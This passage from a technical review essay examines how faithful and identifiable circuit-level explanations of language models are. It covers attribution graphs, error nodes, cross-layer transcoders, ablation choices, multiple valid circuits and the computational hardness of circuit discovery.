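Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead of the diagram. They gave every attention link a gate that is either open or shut, then trained finished models further to keep as few gates open as possible while holding the prediction error close to its original level. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links, and its error rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B used 0.44%, and its error rose from 2.25 to 2.29. Circuits for individual tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times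 fewer edges, and it became easier to tell which heads carry a given edge in an attribution graph.

Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. Their result is strong evidence that a model can make similar predictions with far simpler attention. But the simple circuits belong to the retrained model. The original may compute the same answers differently, so someone who needs to know how a model already in use chose its answer would still have to trace that model's dense attention.

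### Features that stay silent

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, and would do so even if researchers understood attention completely. Only active features become nodes. Nearly all of the dictionary's features are inactive at any one token, and the method is practical only because it ignores them. But the model's answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues met this problem when they studied hallucinations, which are false statements that language models present as fact. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people or for questions with known answers suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer in a given case, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph doesn't include those features.

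The graph leaves out inhibition that turns a feature off completely, because it shows only active features and the edges between them. Suppose that a question about a person gives a "can't answer" feature an input of +3, and that the feature needs a positive input to become active. If the name is unknown, the feature is active and appears in the graph with its incoming edge. If the name is familiar, a "known person" feature adds −4, which brings the input to −1. The "can't answer" feature is then off, so the graph omits its node and both incoming edges. The negative edge would have appeared if it had only weakened the feature.

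This problem affects circuits made of attention heads less, because every head is a possible node on every prompt. Wang and colleagues also found their edges by comparing each prompt with one with different names, so anything that changed between the two could show up.

Ameisen and colleagues used a similar comparison. They paired prompts about known people or things with prompts about unknown ones, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and examined features active in at least one prompt of a pair. A feature that is active for Batkin but inactive for Jordan may have been suppressed in the Jordan prompt. They can then add it to Jordan's graph by hand and trace what suppressed it.

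The comparison helps only someone who already has an idea of what to compare. A prompt about an unknown person exposes features that familiarity suppresses, but not features suppressed for some other reason, such as the language of the question. Much of the appeal of attribution graphs is that a researcher can draw one without a hypothesis and find something unexpected. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that adding inactive features by hand gives up part of that advantage.

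They suggest a more automatic search that ablates active features and looks for silent features that a single ablation would switch on. In the example above, removing "known person" would bring the "can't answer" feature back. The search would miss a feature with two suppressors if either alone were enough to silence it. For example, if a feature has one input of +3 and two of −4, removing one of the −4 inputs still leaves a total of −1.

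Diagrams that cover all prompts at once could also leave out suppression. They have to discard interference weights, the meaningless connections that superposition produces, and one way to do this is to keep only weights between features that are sometimes active together. But if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so this filter also discards the weight that causes the suppression.

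## Does a circuit behave as the model does, mistakes included?

An incomplete diagram may still be a good account of a behaviour if the parts it includes behave as the whole model does. The usual evidence is a faithfulness score averaged over many prompts. But models answer most prompts in these tasks correctly, so a circuit can score well even if it gives the right answer on every prompt the model gets wrong.

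### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

GPT-2 small sometimes picks the wrong name. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", it prefers "Courtney" to "Sara", and a circuit that explains how the model chooses names should do the same. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether several circuits reproduce such mistakes. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect-object prompts, and it preferred the wrong name on 884. They then measured how often each circuit made the same choice as the model, separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong.

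They tested the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues and circuits found by three automated methods. ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, searches edge by edge, EAP-IG estimates each edge's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to switch off. The table gives results for mean ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, and resample ablation, which replaces it with values from a single other prompt.

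| Circuit | Size | Correct choices matched (mean) | Errors matched (mean) | Errors matched (resample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit reproduces the model's error on only about 15% of those prompts. Overall agreement doesn't show this. A rule that always named the indirect object would agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts, slightly more than the circuit does (98.8%), without reproducing any of the model's errors.

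All three automated methods searched for circuits whose output probabilities match the model's, on errors as well as successes, so their objective did not favor right answers. The EAP-IG circuit contains a fifth of all the edges in GPT-2 small, but under mean ablation it still fails to reproduce more than half of the model's errors.

### Close calls and rare errors

Small margins between the two names don't fully explain these gaps. When the model errs, the two names tend to have nearly equal logits, so a small difference between circuit and model can reverse the choice. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the model had given by about the same margin. The 26-head circuit matched 94.9% of these correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. The EAP-IG circuit matched 81.9% of the correct answers and 42.4% of the errors.

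On multiple-choice science questions, close calls explain more of the gap between how often circuits match the model's correct answers and how often they match its errors. A circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers to a set of hard questions and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers with margins similar to those of the errors, it matched only 46.7%. On a set of easier questions, however, circuits for Gemma-2 2B matched correct answers 15 to 21 percentage points more often than errors, even when margins were similar.

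Circuits may also match a model's errors less often than its correct answers because the search methods have too few errors to work with. Errors made up only about 1% of the indirect-object prompts used to build the circuits. But Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the hard science questions used to build its circuit, and a circuit with 1% of the model's edges still matched 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of errors. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on the indirect-object task raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

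Some circuits do reproduce errors well. Zhang and colleagues also studied a four-layer model that completes docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside Python functions, by naming the function's next argument. The model chooses among 14 names and is wrong on 35% of prompts. A 500-edge circuit from EAP-IG gave the same wrong answer on 69.4% of these errors, compared with about 7% for guessing. It matched only 65.6% of the model's correct answers, so it copies the model roughly but is not biased towards correct answers. These results depend on the ablation: when the researchers replaced the missing parts with learned constants instead of averages, the same 500 edges matched about 90% of correct answers and 60% of errors.

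### What the missing heads were doing

To find out what the 26-head circuit lacks, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add to it, each at a particular token position. They chose 63 additions and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

Two controls show that the extra heads carry specific information about which prompts the model will get wrong. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Pushing the circuit's output towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

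Much of that information concerns the object in the sentence, such as the bone. Some of the added heads read the object and change what the S-inhibition heads pass on, so that the name movers attend to the wrong name. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. They replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what those heads would have read from the word "snack", and left the rest of the prompt alone. This restored the correct name in 107 cases. When they repeated the change but held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier values, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of the object matters.

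Another part of the effect comes from five heads in the first layer, which alter the name movers' keys for the correct name. Copying only these altered keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Wang and colleagues' diagram has no node at the object, and nothing in their three-step procedure depends on it. So their account of how the model finds the right name may be sound, while the model's actual choice also depends on something the account omits. Including it means adding 63 nodes, which more than triples the total. These additions cover errors on fewer than 1% of prompts, and a quarter of those errors remain unexplained.

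### Looking for the worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which circuits do worst. For each of three tasks, they paired every one of 1,000 prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted prompts, making one million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the original prompt, with everything outside the circuit set to values from the corrupted prompt, and computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's.

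| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst indirect-object cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even when that word wasn't in the prompt it was completing. Something outside the circuit must therefore strongly influence the answer. The circuit for choosing a later year matched the model much better, and its most likely answer was the same as the model's even in the ten worst cases.

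This test is harsher than the usual one. In the standard indirect-object data, a prompt and its corrupted partner differ only in the names, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the object and the place differ. Parts of the model outside the circuit could then bring in information about the wrong object. This makes the averages hard to compare with those from other studies, but it exposes the kind of dependence on the object that Zhang and colleagues later traced.

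### A score belongs to a method

Even the average on an ordinary set of prompts changes with the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices a researcher has to make, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what values to insert and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

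They then varied the test for the 26-head circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Using values from a single other prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially. The version that best represents Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablates edges at specific token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger logit advantage than the full model did. Zhang and colleagues later reported a similar spread for the same 26 heads, which scored 0.96 under mean ablation and 0.64 under resample ablation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

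A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit appears to recover 100% if they average first. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first.

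The example also shows that an average can be excellent even when two individual matches are poor. On the real prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

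They think part of this sensitivity is unavoidable because the ablation helps define the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge in the model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing its value with zero destroys that information, so a circuit tested this way needs the edge. Replacing it with the value from another prompt changes nothing, so a circuit tested that way can leave the edge out. Both circuits are correct, but for slightly different tasks. Likewise, a researcher who wants the indirect-object circuit to include whatever makes the model say a name at all should use zeros, and one who takes that for granted should use averages.

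A faithfulness of 87% is therefore meaningful only together with the method that produced it. But Miller and colleagues think some choices of method are plainly better than others. For example, researchers who propose a set of edges should test it by ablating edges.

### How well the replacement model matches

The tests so far compare answers, but two systems can reach the same answers in different ways. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) makes this point about faithfulness and completeness scores, which reflect only a model's final performance. The problem is more serious for feature graphs than for circuits of attention heads, which are made of the model's own parts. Feature graphs are built from transcoders, which are separate networks that imitate those parts.

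The simplest check is to run the replacement model by itself. The one for 18L picked the same next token as 18L on only about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call this a hard test, because one mistake anywhere in the computation can spoil the output. But they used only prompts on which 18L predicts the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the result doesn't show whether the replacement model makes the same mistakes as 18L.

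This failure rate does not apply to attribution graphs, because the error terms make the local replacement model give the same answer as the original model on the prompt it was built for, even when that answer is wrong. The replacement model therefore could not fail the test that Zhang and colleagues devised. A useful test would instead measure how much of the answer can be traced to features and how much comes from error nodes.

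### Where error nodes hide the cause

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a reader can't trace an influence back past one. Ameisen and colleagues give an example where the tracing stops almost at once. A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show how Haiku recognised the request.

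Ameisen and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the prompt is unlike ordinary text and the transcoder probably predicts the model's activity badly on it. People are likely to want explanations of how a model handles unusual prompts, because these include many attempts to get around its safeguards.

Scores for whole graphs can be high even when the transcoder misses a good deal. Draye and colleagues tested CLT-Forge on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B and report graph completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8, though the transcoders explain only 70% to 80% of the variation in the MLP outputs.

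Error nodes also behave unrealistically when researchers change part of the circuit, because an error term stays constant while the computation it stands for would normally respond to the change. Suppose a component's true output is 10, of which the features reconstruct 8 and the error node supplies 2. If weakening an earlier feature lowers the true output to 5 and the reconstruction to 4, the local replacement model still adds 2 and gets 6, which no longer matches the true output.

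### Perturbing the model and the graph

For this reason, the important tests compare what happens after a change. Ameisen and colleagues ran three kinds.

They first ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's total influence in the graph, counting indirect paths, predicted the size of the effect better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. This supports their use of total influence for pruning.

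Next, they measured the effect of each ablation on later features. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are larger. Few pairs had a strong influence in the graph and no measured effect, or the reverse. But the test does not check whether the graph correctly predicts the sign or exact size of an effect.

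The third and most general test compared how the original model and the local replacement model responded, at each later layer, to the same change. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8. (The cosine is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.) The normalised squared error was about 0.4. This is consistent with the cosine, because at 0.8 even a prediction of ideal length misses 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared size of the real change.

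After that, the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size could be very inaccurate, and larger dictionaries made this worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause, since a real model rescales the residual stream when its contents grow. They also froze attention patterns in both models, so the comparison leaves out any effect a change would have had on attention.

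The graphs are therefore most reliable for steps between nearby layers. A path from a model's first layers to its last consists of such steps, and the evidence for the whole path is weaker than the evidence for the individual steps.

### Steps that the transcoder skips

With the Copenhagen prompt, the mismatch is different. The per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph hides this. Ameisen and colleagues also see a benefit in collapsing such chains, since a per-layer graph can fail to trace a long chain if one of its features is missing.

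*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML paper, argues that training encourages such omissions. Its central experiment uses a hand-built network with two layers and four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1. The network determines whether both a ≠ b and c ≠ d. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, and one neuron in the second layer checks that both are present. Because the researchers set the weights, they know that the computation has two steps.

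A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, matching combinations of inputs directly to the final result. A graph made from these features would show one step, even though deleting the second-layer neuron stops the real network from computing the answer. A per-layer transcoder kept both steps.

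The cause is the sparsity loss, which penalizes active features but adds very little penalty for the extra layers that a feature writes to. The loss depends on the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, the joined vector is only √4 = 2 times as long as a single decoder vector, so the loss penalizes that feature less than it would four separate features.

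In the longer version of the work, posted on the forum LessWrong, the researchers looked for the same tendency in real language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. The researchers also compared graphs for Gemma-2 2B at the word "sell", which appears in a list of verbs, as the model recited the MIT licence, a standard software licence. The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, and this absence suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

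The made-up licence is good evidence that the verb features do something general in Gemma. It does not settle which graph is more accurate overall, and the researchers say that the per-layer transcoder could be adding intermediate steps that the model does not take. Per-layer transcoders can misrepresent what a model computes. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a one-layer model that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature just for that point, although the model processes it like any other. Memorising the point let the transcoder handle it with fewer active features.

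Olah also gives a reason to expect limits on such errors. A transcoder has to match the model's state after every layer. Similarly, two sorting methods that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same method. The argument is strongest for per-layer transcoders, which compute each layer's output only from that layer's input. A cross-layer transcoder can match every state but still compute a later state from much earlier information, as it did in the two-step network. In Olah's example, most of the problem went away when the transcoder was trained to respond to small changes in its input the way the model does, but he presents this as a preliminary result.

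### Graphs as hypotheses

Defenders of attribution graphs can accept that the replacement model is sometimes wrong. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as a source of circuit hypotheses, which researchers can then check and refine with interventions. A graph with many errors may still suggest a mechanism that nobody would have guessed, and the evidence for that mechanism comes from changing the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related argument that, for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the intervention either confirms or refutes the explanation.

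The published interventions support this defence. In the graph for "36 + 59 =", Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 plus 9, which is strong evidence that the two paths are separate. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

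Most of the tests are less exact than this. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse". They usually changed whole groups of features at once and checked only whether later groups and the output moved in the expected direction. Often they had to reverse a group's activity instead of removing it. In the acronym example, they had to reverse one group at five times its original strength before the output clearly changed. They also tended to try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

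Some arrows were almost certain to pass the suppression test. With attention frozen, a direct arrow is the linear effect of one feature on another, so suppressing the first feature will almost certainly lower the second. If a graph claims that A excites B, B excites C and C promotes a word, suppressing A therefore tests only the steps after B.

Other studies have compared features from the graphs with alternatives. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), ablating the features and paths that circuit tracing had picked out changed a model's output far more than ablating random ones. This is a weak test, because most random features have little to do with the prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to image generators, used a stricter comparison. In one generator, features that the graph linked together were better targets for correcting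 a colour bias than features that were merely active together. Changing the linked features also destroyed the pictured object less often, though it still destroyed a third of the objects.

Together, the interventions are evidence that the main groups in a published figure affect the answer in roughly the way its arrows show. They provide much less support for individual features, the strength of edges or long chains, and they were mostly run on cases the model got right. For instance, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces feature circuits for how AI agents store and retrieve information, but only on cases that a judge model had marked as correct. Finding out why an agent remembered something wrongly would require tracing the failures.

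## Is there one right circuit, and can it be found?

A faithfulness test compares one circuit with the model, so it doesn't show whether a different circuit would pass too. If several would, a researcher who publishes one of them has no evidence for preferring it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine a single value for it, and some critics argue that circuits usually aren't identifiable. Even if one circuit is clearly the best, for example because it is the smallest that reproduces the behaviour, finding it may take more computation than anyone has.

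### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, a logic function that is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation of this network has to identify the simpler logic steps the network computes along the way, such as AND and OR, and the neurons that hold each result.

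Researchers look for such explanations in two ways. Some find a circuit first and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2 small. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for the neurons that carry it out. Each approach has two stages, and Méloux and colleagues found more than one answer at every stage of both.

| Approach | Question | Answers for the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
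| Circuit first | Which circuits compute XOR perfectly by themselves? | 85 |
| Circuit first | Which logic steps could a circuit's neurons stand for? | 536 sets per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
| Algorithm first | Which algorithms match the network? | Both of the two they tried |
| Algorithm first | Which neurons carry out the algorithm? | 159 placements for the two algorithms together |

One of the two algorithms checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and accepts either. Méloux and colleagues tested each algorithm with interchange interventions. They ran the network on one input, replaced the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate result with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. All 159 placements passed every test.

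As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation. The true counts are higher, because the search skipped the densest circuits.

Many of the 85 circuits are probably close variants, because the XOR network has only 18 connections and two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection. The two algorithms differ substantively, though, and choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out.

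It is less clear how far the result applies to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to about four. A language model does many things with the same parts, which might reduce the number further. But the same researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few small layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

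### Different edges, same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in the Pythia models. Their copying task follows the same rule for all words, so they varied only how common the words were. They used four frequency bands and a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For each condition in each of five models, they extracted three circuits from fresh samples of words, for a total of 75 circuits.

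They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. Most of the difference between bands therefore comes from repeating the search. A difference between one circuit for rare words and one for common words is weak evidence that the model copies them in different ways.

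To test whether the remaining difference matters, they started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, these additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words from that band and by 73 points on other words. Edges that looked specific to rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as a full circuit. Swapping the model's internal state at the last position worked as well between prompts from different bands as between prompts from the same band.

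A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests could have detected a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. This time the same tests did find a clear difference. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

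This is good evidence that circuits with different edges can describe one mechanism. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to subjects also supported this. The tests can't rule out finer differences, because they treat an edge as the same at every token position and do not cover features inside a component.

Many studies use a coarser test that would have hidden this variety. It keeps every edge that leaves a selected component, including edges the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions reached an accuracy 85 points higher under this test than when only those edges stayed intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend scoring only the selected edges, repeating the search at least three times, and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges for a given band appeared in all three runs.

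### One circuit, several mechanisms

Standard search methods can also make the opposite mistake. They average each edge's importance over all the prompts in a dataset, so they return one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing prompts from two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In the box task, the prompt lists some objects and their boxes, then names one of the boxes again, and the model has to say what is in it.

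The table gives each circuit's normalised faithfulness score in Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Each circuit contains 5% of the model's edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit fails on box prompts and the box circuit fails on addition prompts, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. Its edges show that it combines two mechanisms, though its scores do not. Of those edges, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

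Researchers would not normally mix addition with boxes, but a single task can also contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two in the sentence about the store, and found a separate circuit for each variant. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits also worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

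The seven pairs are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 are harder to interpret because one mechanism may contain the other. The seven pairs had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the overlap between Bayat Makou and colleagues' interchangeable circuits in Pythia-1.4B. The models and circuit sizes differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that overlap doesn't reliably show whether two circuits use the same mechanism. To find out, researchers have to try each circuit on the other's prompts.

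Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts for which similar edges matter, then finding a circuit for each group. Their method separated different tasks perfectly and mostly kept apart the variants in the seven clearest pairs. For the other pairs, its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. So far, the method reliably detects only large differences in mechanism.

### How the counterfactual decides what counts as a cause

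Most of these searches compare an original prompt with a counterfactual one, so they miss edges that carry the same information in both. This happened in the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues examined. In the Pythia copying task, the two prompts differ only in the repeated words, so the search drops any edge that carries only other information, even if the model couldn't copy without it.

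The result also depends on which prompt the experimenter starts from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a tiny system in which two nodes, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either node is 1. If X is 1 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual, giving just one node its counterfactual value changes nothing, because the other still produces a 1. An experimenter who changes one node at a time would conclude that neither matters. Starting from X = 0 and setting either node to 1 does change the output, so both seem important. If the output required both nodes to be 1, the results would be reversed.

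Philosophers call this overdetermination, because there are two causes and either would have been enough. It also occurs in real models. Ablating all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small had little effect because backup heads took over.

The kind of ablation can also change the conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges specific to one band helped that band more than the others, but only by 2 to 3 percentage points. This advantage disappeared with zero ablation, which suggests that it came from the ablation method. But zero ablation also left the larger models close to failing, so any advantage would have been hard to detect in them.

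### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods detected brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. According to the paper, interpretability methods have a similar problem because they can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

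The paper's own experiments use probes, simple classifiers that predict some piece of information from a model's activations. A probe on any layer of BERT, an early Google language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. But it did not do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Some of the information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

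For circuits, the paper relies on other work. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations in both random and trained networks, and Sutter and colleagues proved that algorithm-first methods can in general match an algorithm to a random network.

The proposed remedy is to run the same method on a set of randomised networks and count how many give a result at least as good as the real one. With *B* random networks, the p-value is

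p = (1 + number at least as good) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks does as well, p is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The more common control compares a circuit with random edges in the same trained model. Each of the 75 Pythia circuits beat 100 random sets of edges, which shows that the chosen edges matter, but not how often the method would find something convincing in an untrained network.

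This objection is weaker against a circuit whose removal destroys a real ability, since a random network has no such ability to lose. The names and algorithms that researchers assign to a circuit's parts are more vulnerable to it, and Méloux and colleagues found the most alternative explanations that fit at that level.

### Are many valid circuits harmless?

A pragmatist could accept all of this and still argue that it may not matter which circuit a researcher draws, if rival circuits lead to the same predictions about what will happen when someone changes the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic position as a reasonable response to their results.

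The system with nodes A and B shows that circuits can pass the usual tests without meeting this condition. A circuit with only A reproduces the system's output for every input, and so does a circuit with only B. They are the same size, so minimality is no basis for choosing between them. But both make false predictions when an experimenter intervenes on A. If X is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, the system still outputs 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. If X is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the system outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes is always right. As *Dead Salmons* points out, adding interventions to the test can only shrink the set of perfect circuits.

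In the XOR network, however, 159 placements passed the intervention tests. For each algorithm, the tests intervened only on its own intermediate steps, so two explanations could both be right about their own steps and make no prediction about each other's. Having several such explanations is harmless to someone who needs only the predictions they share.

The Pythia circuits support the pragmatist best, because they work on each other's prompts. But in the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on only 78% to 93% of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues exchanged whole circuits and whole internal states, but did not check what each circuit predicts when a single disputed edge is disabled. The circuits are therefore interchangeable as summaries of how well the model copies, but perhaps not as guides to editing it.

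The difference matters to someone who wants to switch an ability off. In Pythia, knowing any one of the 75 circuits would have been enough, since removing it cut accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six. In GPT-2 small, someone who knew only about the name movers would have disabled them and left the ability almost intact.

### Why the best circuit may be out of reach

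GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 10⁴³ subsets, too many to find the smallest faithful circuit by trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any shortcut always works. They studied networks made only of MLP layers, with each neuron as a node, and stated common questions about circuits as precise computational problems.

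Many of these problems are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do some *u* or fewer neurons give the network's answer on one input by themselves? | NP-complete |
| Do some *u* or fewer neurons give its answer on every possible input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still |
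| Would ablating some *u* or fewer neurons change the answer? | NP-complete |
| Would copying in some *k* or fewer activations from another input switch the answer to that input's? | NP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer neurons include a part of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits of limited size are there? | #P-complete for one input |
| Which circuit gives the answer on one input and contains a known neuron whose removal breaks it? | Polynomial time |
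| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Polynomial time |

NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones whose solutions are easy to check. #P-complete problems ask how many solutions there are, which is at least as hard as finding one. The difficulty remains even when the network's depth is limited. Under the same kind of assumption, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a sufficient circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons.

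Adolfi and colleagues call the second-to-last kind of circuit in the table quasi-minimal. One can be found quickly by deleting the network's neurons one by one until the answer changes. Some deletion must change it, because a network with every neuron deleted normally doesn't give the full network's answer. The circuit just before that deletion is sufficient, and the deleted neuron is a known breaking point. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may still be almost as large as the network and full of neurons that do nothing.

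They also found an exception for backups. Checking whether an answer stays the same when any *k* neurons are removed from a chosen group is feasible if the group is small, however large the rest of the network is.

### What the hardness results imply

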